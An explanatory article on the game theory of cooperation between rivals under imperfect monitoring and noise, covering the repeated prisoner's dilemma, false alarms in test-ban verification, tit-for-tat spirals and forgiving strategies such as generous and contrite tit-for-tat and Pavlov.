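# Imperfect Monitoring and Noise in the Game Theory of Cooperation Between Rivals

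## What makes it hard to cooperate with a rival you cannot observe clearly?

Rivals often do better by holding back together than by competing without limit. Firms that sell the same product earn more if none of them floods the market, and two nuclear powers spend less and face less risk if neither develops new weapons. Courts do not enforce most of these bargains, so each side keeps its part only as long as it believes the other does, and the evidence for that belief is sometimes wrong. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, call this the problem of cooperation under imperfect monitoring, and they call random errors in the evidence "noise". It is hard to decide how to respond to a possible sign of cheating, because ignoring every doubtful sign invites cheating, while punishing every one can wreck an agreement that everybody was keeping.

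The United States and China are arguing over evidence of this sort. On 22 June 2020 the nuclear-test monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) detected two tiny tremors, 12 seconds apart, in the region of China's Lop Nur test site. In a speech reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a nuclear test that day. He said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for new American tests. According to CTBTO (2026), the tremors were far weaker than those from a blast of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, the size at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion. It said these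 data alone do not allow a confident judgement of the tremors' cause. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. By October the two governments were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026).

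### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard model for such a relationship is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (keep the agreement) or defect (break it). Each player's own payoff depends on both choices:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the rival cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the rival defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival can work this out too, so both defect and earn 1 when they could have earned 3, even if neither is malicious or confused. The usual definition of the prisoner's dilemma also requires that steady cooperation beat taking turns at exploiting each other. That holds here, since two rounds of mutual cooperation (2R) give each player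 6, while exploiting once and being exploited once (T + S) gives 5.

Repetition can discourage defection, because a player who defects today can lose something tomorrow. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It can represent patience or the chance that there will be a next round. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a laboratory study by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, used the chance of another round. Each pair of subjects had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, so δ was 7/8 and a match would last eight rounds on average. If players know in advance which round is last, they have nothing to lose by defecting in it, so cooperation fails there, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

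Suppose now that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect for ever, and that each sees the other's moves perfectly. A player who always cooperates earns

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who cheats earns T once and P in every round after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

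δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above this is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or one half. A player who cheats gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, and at δ = ½ the discounted losses add up to exactly the 2 points gained. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14.

The threat behind this result is credible because a player who expects permanent defection can do no better than defect too. For the same reason, repetition does not guarantee cooperation. Two players who defect from the first round on are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Fudenberg and colleagues make this point about the folk theorems, the general results on what patient players can sustain. These theorems show that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen.

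Under permanent punishment, a single mistake also ends cooperation for good. If the evidence wrongly points to cheating in 5% of rounds, an agreement that both sides keep has only a 36% chance of lasting 20 rounds (0.95^20). This is why much of the theory deals with punishments that end after a set time.

### What each side can see

Reciprocity requires that a player can tell cooperation from defection. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) calls this ability recognition. The derivation above assumed what game theorists call perfect monitoring, in which every player sees for certain what the others did. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road come close to perfect monitoring, because each can read the other's price board. A ban on large nuclear tests also comes close. The CTBTO's network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, and a state could hardly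 hope to hide a test of that size.

Under imperfect public monitoring, all players see the same signal, which reveals the others' actions only with error. Two farmers who agree to limit what they pump from a shared well can both read the water level, but when it drops, the farmer who kept to his limit cannot tell whether his neighbour overpumped or the summer was dry. Similarly, member states draw on the same seismic records from the treaty network and judge for themselves what caused a tremor. A common signal helps because the players can agree beforehand on what reading will count as a violation, and they will all know when it has occurred.

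Under private monitoring, each player sees its own signal, so the two sides can disagree about what happened and may not know that they disagree. If a man's apology to a friend lands in her spam folder, he may think they have made up while she thinks he is ignoring her. In arms control, the private signals are satellite images, intercepted messages and informants' reports, which governments guard closely. A state that suddenly faces a penalty may have no idea what its rival thinks it saw, so the penalty looks like unprovoked cheating.

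Real disputes mix public and private signals. The seismic record of the Lop Nur tremors is shared, but in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, declined to tell NPR whether Washington had intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strong the American case looks to US officials.

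Noise can also enter at two points. In an implementation error, a player makes a move it did not intend, as when an army unit never receives the order to stand down. In the main treatments of an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, the computer reversed one intended move in eight, told the player whose move it had changed, and showed the other player only the resulting move. In a perception error, a player makes the move it intended, but the rival misreads it. After an implementation error that both sides can see, they agree that a defection took place, and the side at fault knows it and can make amends, but after a perception error the accused has nothing to own up to. If both sides copy each other's last move, either kind of error can start a long run of retaliation.

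### False alarms and missed violations

Anyone judging the evidence can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is evidence of cheating when everyone complied, and its probability per round is the false-alarm rate, α. A missed violation is cheating that raises no alarm. If cheating raises an alarm with probability q, the detection rate, then it is missed with probability 1 − q.

In August 1997 the test-ban network raised a false alarm when it recorded a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. Initial analysis allowed for a location on land and found explosion-like signals, according to NORSAR's *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (1997), and spokesmen for the US State and Defense departments spoke publicly of "explosive characteristics". Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, showed why it had to be an earthquake. It occurred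 well offshore, under some 400 metres of water, and an aftershock followed about four hours later. Its compressional waves were weak relative to its shear waves, which is typical of earthquakes but not explosions. The network's nearest station, which could have helped settle the matter early, was out of action that day.

Washington still needed more than two months to rule out a nuclear test. Even then, the CIA's expert panel would not say for certain that the event was an earthquake, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). Part of the delay may have been institutional. The Federation of American Scientists reports that once an allegation of secret testing had gone up the chain of command, high officials found it difficult to say it was false.

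Missed violations are harder to illustrate because they leave no record. The Lop Nur event may be one. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives three possibilities: the explosion was too small for the network to detect, the data centre overlooked it, or there was no explosion.

Becoming more suspicious of a rival catches more cheating but also raises more false alarms, as an invented example shows. Suppose analysts condense all their evidence into a single suspicion score. The score follows a bell curve centered on 0 when the rival complies and on 2 when it cheats, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The two curves overlap, so a score of 1 could come from either. The analysts can choose only the threshold above which they raise the alarm.

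| Alarm threshold | False-alarm rate (α) | Detection rate (q) | Missed violations (1 − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 69% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 93% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 cuts the share of violations missed from half to a sixth, but it multiplies the false alarms by seven. With one round a month, an innocent rival would be accused about every six months instead of every three or four years. Each alarm is also weaker evidence of cheating. If the rival cheats in 5% of rounds, an alarm is right a little more than half the time at the higher threshold and only 22% of the time at the lower one. The best threshold depends on how much harm an undetected violation does compared with a wrongful punishment.

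Only better evidence can reduce false alarms and missed violations at the same time. If improved instruments raised the average score for cheating from 2 to 3, a threshold of 1.5 would still give 7% false alarms but would catch 93% of violations instead of 69%. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment* describes an American test on 30 September 2026 that used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of decoupled nuclear blasts. Access matters as much as instruments. Newsday reported Yeaw's complaint that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada.

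A cheat, by contrast, tries to make the two curves overlap more. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies that found that muffling a blast in rock, known as decoupling, can shrink its apparent size 20 to 40 times. A 500-tonne test would then look like one of roughly 12 to 25 tonnes. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR that the Lop Nur signal, if it came from an unmuffled explosion, would correspond to perhaps tens of tons. The signal is therefore about what a hidden test of several hundred tons should produce, but a small natural earthquake could also have produced it.

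### Why arms restraint looks like this game, and when it does not

Two rivals deciding whether to arm face roughly a prisoner's dilemma. A state that arms while its rival holds back gains an edge and leaves the rival exposed, but if both arm, both pay for a balance they could have had for less. Around 1960 Thomas Schelling, an economist who brought game theory into nuclear strategy, argued that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, describes how the prisoner's dilemma then became a common model of the American-Soviet competition, with the cooperative equilibria of the repeated game representing a possible arms control agreement.

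In a security dilemma, steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, used the game to argue that states are more likely to cooperate when exploiting a rival gains them little, when mutual restraint is worth a lot and when mutual hostility does great damage. The formula for δ implies the same three effects. Reducing T from 5 to 4, for instance, lowers the required discount factor from one half to one third.

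Jervis also listed a small loss from being exploited, but the payoff for being exploited, S, does not appear in the formula. Under perfect monitoring, the victim receives S for at most one round before responding, but undetected cheating may continue for many rounds. A state that fears this may refuse to sign an agreement.

Fearon objects to the model because weapons accumulate and states can use them, so he argues that later rounds of an arms race differ from earlier ones and that a state that falls far enough behind may not survive to the next round. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues more broadly that the prisoner's dilemma and its best-known alternative, the stag hunt, are usually inadequate models of why states fail to cooperate.

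In a stag hunt, mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player. Exchanging two of the payoffs, so that R is 5 and T is 3, removes the temptation to cheat a cooperator, but a player may still defect out of fear, because cooperating alone earns 0. A player who believes that the rival will cooperate with probability p expects 5p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) from defecting, so it should cooperate if p is at least one third. The game fits two states that would both prefer to disarm and are held back only by doubt about each other. A false alarm does harm in this game by pushing p below one third, and reassurance can reverse this.

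In deadlock, the opposite case, both sides prefer an arms race to mutual restraint (P is now 3 and R is 1), so no inspection regime, however good, will give them a reason to stop. From outside, deadlock looks the same as a failed prisoner's dilemma, because two states are arming in both. But the two games give a state different reasons to make an accusation. A state that values the agreement will want to be sure before it charges its rival with cheating, while one that wants to leave the agreement can welcome a tremor of doubtful origin. Beijing alleges the second motive when it calls the American charge a pretext. DiNanno's speech gives that claim some support, since he also said that extending New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, would not have benefited the United States even if the law had allowed it. But China has also rejected three-way limits on nuclear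 arms, so either side, or both, could prefer building to restraint.

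## How can one false signal set off a cycle of retaliation?

Tit-for-tat is the best-known way to punish a cheat without ending cooperation for good. A player who uses it cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players will cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake, but a single mistake can lead them to retaliate against each other indefinitely.

### Tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments

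Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. For the first, Axelrod recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), game theorists submitted 14 programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, in games of exactly 200 moves. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry. It won with an average of 504 points a game, compared with the 600 that each player earns when both always cooperate.

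Axelrod then published the results and asked for new entries. He received 62 from six countries, and the entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. The players no longer knew how long a game would last, and the average was 151 moves. Rapoport sent in tit-for-tat again, and it won again.

The top eight programs in the first tournament were the eight that never defected first, at least until the last few moves. They differed in how they responded to defection. James Friedman's program, which defected forever after a single defection by its opponent, came seventh. A program that defected only after two defections in a row by its opponent would have won. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample, but nobody submitted it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came only 24th. By then other contestants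 had written programs that exploited forgiveness, including one that defected on alternate moves and so never triggered its retaliation.

Amnon Rapoport, who had co-written the sixth-placed entry in the first tournament, later reanalysed that tournament's data with Seale and Colman. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), they argue that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the payoffs. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving programs and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns, so its original victory was likely but not certain.

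Neither tournament included accidental moves, but one game showed how an accident would set off a cycle of retaliation. The Swiss mathematician Johann Joss had entered a version of tit-for-tat that defected 10% of the time after its opponent cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, it first did this on the sixth move. Tit-for-tat retaliated on the seventh, Joss's program retaliated on the eighth, and the two kept defecting in turn. On the 25th move, Joss's program defected unprovoked again, and from then on both defected on every move. The final score was 241 to 236. Joss's program defected by design, but tit-for-tat would have reacted the same way to an accidental defection.

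### Two tit-for-tat players after one error

Suppose that players A and B both use tit-for-tat and that in round 3 A means to cooperate but defects by mistake.

| Round | A | B | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |

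In round 4, B defects in response to the defection of round 3, while A copies B's last move and cooperates. In round 5, A defects in response to B's defection. Both players follow their rule perfectly from round 4 on, but the alternation never stops, and each earns an average of 2.5 a round instead of 3. Axelrod calls this an echo. It is the simplest retaliation spiral, a run of defections in which each side responds to the other's last one.

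Only another error can change the pattern. In round 7, A is due to defect and B to cooperate. If A's defection comes out as cooperation, both players have cooperated and the retaliation ends. If B's cooperation comes out as defection, both have defected, and they will keep defecting, earning 1 each, until another error occurs.

A misread move has the same effect. If A had cooperated in round 3 and B had taken it for a defection, the table would be identical from round 4 onwards, but each player would believe that the other had defected first. Both can also feel wronged after an implementation error if the player who made it does not know. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a 2005 competition in which the organisers reversed one move in ten at random. Players did not know when their own moves had been reversed, and they could not tell whether the other player's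 moves were intended.

### Why even rare errors do lasting damage

The long-run result follows from each player copying the other's previous move. A's move in round 3 determines B's in round 4, which determines A's in round 5, and so on. Likewise, B's move in round 3 determines A's in round 4, which determines B's in round 5. The game therefore consists of two separate chains of copied moves, with one move from each chain in every round.

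An error switches a chain from cooperation to defection, and the chain stays there until another error switches it back. Errors are equally likely in both directions, so in the long run each chain spends half its time in defection. The chance that both players cooperate in a given round is then ½ × ½, or one quarter. Mutual defection, A exploiting B and B exploiting A also have a chance of one quarter each. The average payoff is

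(R + S + T + P) / 4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

Two players who tossed a coin before every move would earn the same.

The error rate ε, the chance that one player's move in one round comes out wrong, does not appear in this result. When errors are rarer, spirals start less often but last longer, because only another error can end them. With ε at 1% and two moves in every round, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average, and the next comes about 50 rounds later. With ε at 0.1%, each interval averages about 500 rounds.

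The error rate does determine how fast payoffs fall. The chance that a given chain is in defection in round n is

x = [1 − (1 − 2ε)ⁿ] / 2,

which starts near zero and rises towards one half. Weighting the four payoffs by their chances gives an expected payoff of 3 − x − x² in that round.

| Round | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.99 | 2.90 | 2.57 |
| 100 | 2.90 | 2.38 | 2.25 |
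| 1,000 | 2.38 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Players who care little about the distant future therefore lose little. If ε is 1%, the weighted average payoff is about 2.90 a round when the discount factor δ is 0.9, and about 2.53 when δ is 0.99. Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain, as the previous section showed, but it also means a tit-for-tat player loses more from errors.

Permanent punishment does worse than tit-for-tat. Once the first error has ended cooperation, later errors cannot restore it, so both players earn about 1 a round from then on, instead of 2.25 under tit-for-tat.

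The effect of an error also depends on the order of moves. In the standard game both players choose at the same moment, but governments often take turns, each responding to the other's last move. Neill (2001) points out in *Optimality Under Noise* that when two tit-for-tat players take turns, one error leads to unbroken mutual punishment instead of alternating exploitation, because each move copies the one just before it. If A defects by mistake, B copies A, A copies B, and nobody cooperates until the next error. Over the long run, play still spends half its time in mutual cooperation and half in mutual punishment, so with rare errors the average payoff is about (3 + 1) / 2, or 2.

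Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that the performance of tit-for-tat "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels". The long-run average payoff is 3 with no errors but 2.25 with any error rate above zero, so the theory of error-free play is a poor guide even to play with very few errors. Au and Nau cite Molander, Bendor (1987) and Axelrod and Dion (1988) among the works that showed more generally that strategies that do well without noise may do badly with it. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the three main remedies researchers had by then: generosity, contrition and a different strategy called Pavlov.

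### What Axelrod found and advised in 1984

Axelrod had already tested the effect of errors by rerunning his first tournament with a 1% chance that a player would misread any given move. Players defected much more often, but to his surprise tit-for-tat still came first. He explained that it often fell into long cycles of retaliation, but another misreading could end them, whereas less forgiving programs recovered less easily.

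This is consistent with the calculation above, because a tournament ranks programs against one another. Tit-for-tat can come first while scoring much less than it would without errors. In a 200-move game with 1% of moves misread, two tit-for-tat players would score about 490 points each on average instead of 600, a loss of nearly a fifth, but errors lower most of their competitors' scores too.

Tit-for-tat also lost its lead in the larger second tournament when Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of moves. It dropped out of the top ten, and average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. It finished behind a program by Otto Borufsen that works much like tit-for-tat but can break out of alternating defections. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Knight and colleagues acknowledge, because many contestants would have built in ways of handling errors if the rules had mentioned them. Nobody can rerun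 Axelrod's own test exactly, because the code for the first tournament has not survived.

Axelrod recognised the danger, comparing tit-for-tat to family feuds in Albania and the Middle East, where each injury repays the last and the original offence is eventually forgotten. He suggested that it might be better "to return only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". If both sides did this, each answer would be 10% smaller than the one before, and the seventh would be less than half the size of the original offence. If each answer were instead 10% larger, the retaliation would double by about the seventh. Ordinary tit-for-tat returns exactly what it receives, so the retaliation stays the same size.

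For the Cold War, Axelrod took up a proposal by the political scientist Richard Betts that the United States should automatically move one division for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised in Eastern Europe. The response would be predictable, and small enough to keep each side's preparations from driving the other's. Axelrod also wanted it to be prompt. He argued that if the answer is delayed, the other side learns that it can gain by defecting, and he applied this to Soviet moves that seemed designed to probe the limits of arms control agreements. A partial response is easier with divisions than in a game where a player can only cooperate or defect. In such a game, a nine-tenths response could mean punishing nine defections out of ten.

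### The Korean airliner of 1983

Real rivals, unlike tit-for-tat players, can also explain their actions. Au and Nau retell a British officer's story from the trenches of the First World War, where the two sides had settled into an informal peace. A German salvo landed while soldiers of both armies were standing in the open, and the British began swearing. A German then climbed onto his parapet and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery". According to Au and Nau, the apology convinced the British because it fitted the way the German infantry had behaved until then. A tit-for-tat player responds only to the other side's last move, so it would not take that earlier behavior into account.

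There was no such apology in Wu and Axelrod's Cold War example. On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed into prohibited Soviet airspace at about the time of a planned missile test. A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. Washington condemned the attack, Moscow claimed the plane had been spying, and relations worsened sharply for a short time.

The beginning looks like an echo. The airliner was off course by mistake, Soviet forces treated the intrusion as hostile, and the United States responded angrily to the shooting, as the Soviet government did in turn. But two tit-for-tat players would have kept retaliating until another error stopped them, whereas this quarrel faded. The two governments continued their Geneva talks on missiles in Europe. The Soviet delegation walked out nearly three months later, when new American missiles began to arrive in West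 Germany, but the dispute over those missiles predated the shooting. The Americans were also reacting to a real act, the killing of 269 people, whatever Soviet commanders believed about the plane. The case is therefore good evidence that an error can start a quarrel between rivals, but weak evidence that the quarrel will then sustain itself.

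## Which forgiving strategies restore cooperation, and what do they cost?

Tit-for-tat breaks down after one error because each player answers every defection it sees with another. Researchers have repaired it by letting some defections go unpunished, by waiting for a second defection before retaliating, or by having players accept punishment for their own mistakes. They have also tried having each player react to its own last payoff instead of copying the other's move. All these changes usually bring two players back to cooperation within a few rounds, but they differ in how much the players lose before then and how much a cheat can gain from the forgiveness. Suppose again that A and B have been cooperating and that A defects by mistake in round 3.

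### Generous tit-for-tat

A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after the rival cooperates. After the rival defects, it cooperates with a fixed probability g and otherwise defects. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes a version in which g is one third for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

With that value, B has a one-in-three chance of forgiving A's mistake in round 4. If B forgives, both cooperate again. If B retaliates, A has the same chance of forgiving in round 5, and the pattern continues until one of them forgives. On average, the mistake leads to two further defections, and the chance that retaliation continues through five such decisions is (2/3)⁵, or 13%.

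With an error rate of 1%, a move that follows cooperation is itself cooperative 99% of the time. A move that follows defection is cooperative 33.7% of the time (⅓ × 0.99 + ⅔ × 0.01). The long-run share of cooperative moves, c, must therefore satisfy

c = 0.99c + 0.337(1 − c),

which gives c = 97%, against 50% for tit-for-tat. The average payoff rises from 2.25 to 2.97.

More forgiveness would repair errors faster, but at some point the rival does better by cheating. For patient players, the largest safe value of g is the smaller of

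1 − (T − R) / (R − S) and (R − P) / (T − P).

The first expression deals with a rival who defects once and then returns to cooperating. That rival gains T − R, or 2 points. If the generous player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g, the rival loses R − S, or 3 points, in the next round. The expected loss of 3(1 − g) is at least as large as the gain when g is no more than one third. The second expression deals with a rival who always defects. It earns T when it is forgiven and P when it isn't, an average of 1 + 4g. That average is 2.33 at g = ⅓ and reaches 3, the payoff from cooperating, only when g is one half. The first limit is lower, so with these payoffs g can be at most one third.

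| Forgiveness (g) | Cooperative moves at 1% errors | Constant defector earns | Rival defecting every other round earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 50% | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.40 | 2.65 |
| ⅓ | 97% | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| ½ | 98% | 3.00 | 3.25 |

A little forgiveness brings most of the benefit. Forgiving one defection in ten, which is one way to read Axelrod's "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat", raises cooperation from 50% to 92% and leaves cheating far less profitable than forgiving one in three does.

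Impatience lowers the safe limit on forgiveness, because the punishment arrives a round later than the gain. With a discount factor δ, the first expression becomes 1 − (T − R) / [δ(R − S)]. The limit is about 26% at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = ⅔.

Molander concluded that a player can be generous in this way without exposing itself to exploitation. That is right in the sense that no rival can do better by cheating than by cooperating. But some rivals will cheat anyway, for instance because they prefer an arms race to mutual restraint. Compared with tit-for-tat, the generous player earns less against a constant defector (0.67 a round instead of about 1), and the defector earns more than twice as much. A state that isn't sure what its rival wants therefore takes a risk even at this level of generosity.

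### Tit-for-two-tats

A tit-for-two-tats player defects only if the rival defected in both of the last two rounds. B ignores A's single mistake in round 3, so both cooperate in round 4. Two such players cooperate about 99% of the time at a 1% error rate, because almost all the defections are errors. In the noisy experiments of Fudenberg and colleagues, the successful strategies also did not retaliate after a first defection.

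A rival who knows it is facing tit-for-two-tats can tell exactly which defections will go unpunished. By defecting every other round, it earns 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4, while the forgiving player averages 1.5. Tit-for-two-tats did badly in Axelrod's second tournament because of rivals like this. Generous tit-for-tat is harder to exploit because it forgives at random, so a rival can't predict which defections will go unpunished.

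### Contrite tit-for-tat

Contrition restores cooperation without letting defections go unpunished, because the player who defected by mistake accepts punishment for it. It relies on the idea of standing, which the economist Robert Sugden introduced to this problem in 1986. Each player is in good or bad standing, and both start in good standing. A player who cooperates is in good standing, and one who defects falls into bad standing unless it was in good standing and its rival was in bad standing in the previous round, in which case the defection counts as justified punishment. A contrite tit-for-tat player cooperates unless it is in good standing and its rival is not.

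| Round | A | A's standing | B | B's standing | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | good | cooperates | good | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | defects by mistake | bad | cooperates | good | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | good | defects | good | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | cooperates | good | cooperates | good | 3 | 3 |

B punishes A once, A accepts it, and cooperation resumes in round 5. Over rounds 3 and 4 each player earns 5 instead of 6, so they share the loss from the accident equally.

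Accepting the punishment is in A's interest as long as δ is above one third. If A defected again in round 4, it would earn 1 instead of 0, but it would stay in bad standing and face the same punishment a round later, earning 0 instead of 3. B has no reason to waive the punishment, because it earns 5 instead of 3 and A won't retaliate. A patient B would not follow ordinary tit-for-tat after A's mistake, because ignoring the mistake would earn it 3 a round, while retaliating would start an alternation that averages 2.5.

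This difference affects whether a rule can last. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone in a population uses it, no small group using another rule can do better. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that constant defection and contrite tit-for-tat are both evolutionarily stable when players make mistakes. Mistakes bring every part of a rule into use. In a cooperative population that never errs, no one has to respond to a defection, so players who would respond differently earn just as much and can spread.

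Boyd's result still allows players to settle into mutual defection, so contrition doesn't guarantee cooperation. But Boerlijst and colleagues note that contrite players can gain a foothold among defectors as easily as tit-for-tat players can, whereas generous players need help. After the first round, a contrite player earns 1 per round against a constant defector, the same as defectors earn from each other, while a generous player averages 0.67.

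### When one side does not know what the other saw

Contrition works only if both players agree on who is in bad standing. Suppose nobody defects in round 3, but B misreads A's cooperation as defection.

| Round | A | B | A believes | B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperates | cooperates | both are in good standing | A is in bad standing |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | B is in bad standing | its own defection was justified |
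| 5 | defects | cooperates | its own defection was justified | A is in bad standing |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | B is in bad standing | its own defection was justified |

The players keep alternating defections as they would under tit-for-tat, and each averages 2.5 points a round. Neither becomes contrite because, by its own record, each player's defections are justified punishment.

The same thing happens after an implementation error if the player who made it doesn't know about it, as in the 2005 competition that Au and Nau described. An army that knows it fired by accident can accept a measured response, but a government that doesn't know its subordinates have broken an agreement will take the same response for aggression.

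A shared signal would help. If A and B both judged standing by the same public reading, a false reading against A would lead both to consider A in bad standing, so A would expect the punishment and know why it was coming. By accepting it, A would lose 3 points once, whereas in the quarrel each side loses half a point a round until another error ends it. But A would have to accept punishment for something it had not done, which a government may find hard to explain at home.

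Players using generous tit-for-tat or tit-for-two-tats don't have to agree on who was at fault, because they can let a defection pass without deciding. In 1993 the sociologist Peter Kollock simulated players who sometimes misperceived each other's contributions. According to *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996), a comment on his work, he found that a generous, forgiving strategy did better than strict reciprocity.

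### Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift

A Pavlov player repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. It therefore cooperates only when both players made the same move in the previous round.

When both players use Pavlov and A defects by mistake in round 3, A earns 5 and keeps defecting, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. In round 4 both defect and earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation in round 5. If B had only misread A's move, cooperation would resume one round later. Pavlov can repair a perception error because mutual defection gives both players the same bad result, and both respond by switching even if they disagree about its cause.

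Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, ran long evolutionary simulations with mutation and selection, and reported Pavlov's success as unexpected. Pavlov's weakness is that a constant defector can exploit it every other round, because it defects after being cheated but returns to cooperation after mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector averages (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 per round, the same as it would get by cooperating. If future payoffs are discounted by any factor δ below 1, a rival does better by defecting, because defecting twice earns 5 + δ and cooperating twice earns only 3 + 3δ. Pavlov is therefore stable only if the temptation payoff T is lower than the standard 5. With T at 4, for example, it is stable when δ is above one half.

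The table compares the strategies when both players use the same one, A defects by mistake, and both know whose mistake it was. The second and third columns show how many points A and B gain or lose in total compared with uninterrupted cooperation. The figures for generous tit-for-tat are averages.

| Strategy | Effect of one error on A | Effect on B | Average payoff at 1% errors | Constant defector earns | Rival defecting every other round earns |
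|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-two-tats | +2 | −3 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | −1 | −1 | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = ⅓) | 0 | −3 | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Pavlov | 0 | −5 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.25 |

All four strategies come within 2% of the error-free payoff of 3, so the choice among them depends mostly on the last two columns and on whether errors are common knowledge. Contrite tit-for-tat looks best here, but this is also the setting that suits it most.

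### Why the tournaments disagree

Strategies in a tournament mostly meet players unlike themselves, which changes the ranking. In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament of the noisy prisoner's dilemma to look for alternatives to tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly. The strategies that did well were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

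Wu and Axelrod compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, a simulation in which successful strategies became more common, and theoretical analysis. They found that a generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Against players who had adapted, a contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective, because it restored cooperation quickly and could not be exploited. They judged that Pavlov was not robust.

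Contrition repairs only a player's own mistakes, so its success depends on whether the other players have adapted to noise. If a contrite player defects by accident against ordinary tit-for-tat, it accepts the retaliation in the next round and cooperation resumes. But if the tit-for-tat player defects by accident, the contrite player retaliates, the tit-for-tat player retaliates in turn, and the two begin alternating defections. In a very long game with rare errors, the contrite player averages about 2.6 per round against tit-for-tat. A generous player with g at one third would average about 2.9 at a 1% error rate, because it can end the retaliation whoever started it. Once the other players can correct their own mistakes, generosity is no longer needed to end retaliation and mostly benefits cheats.

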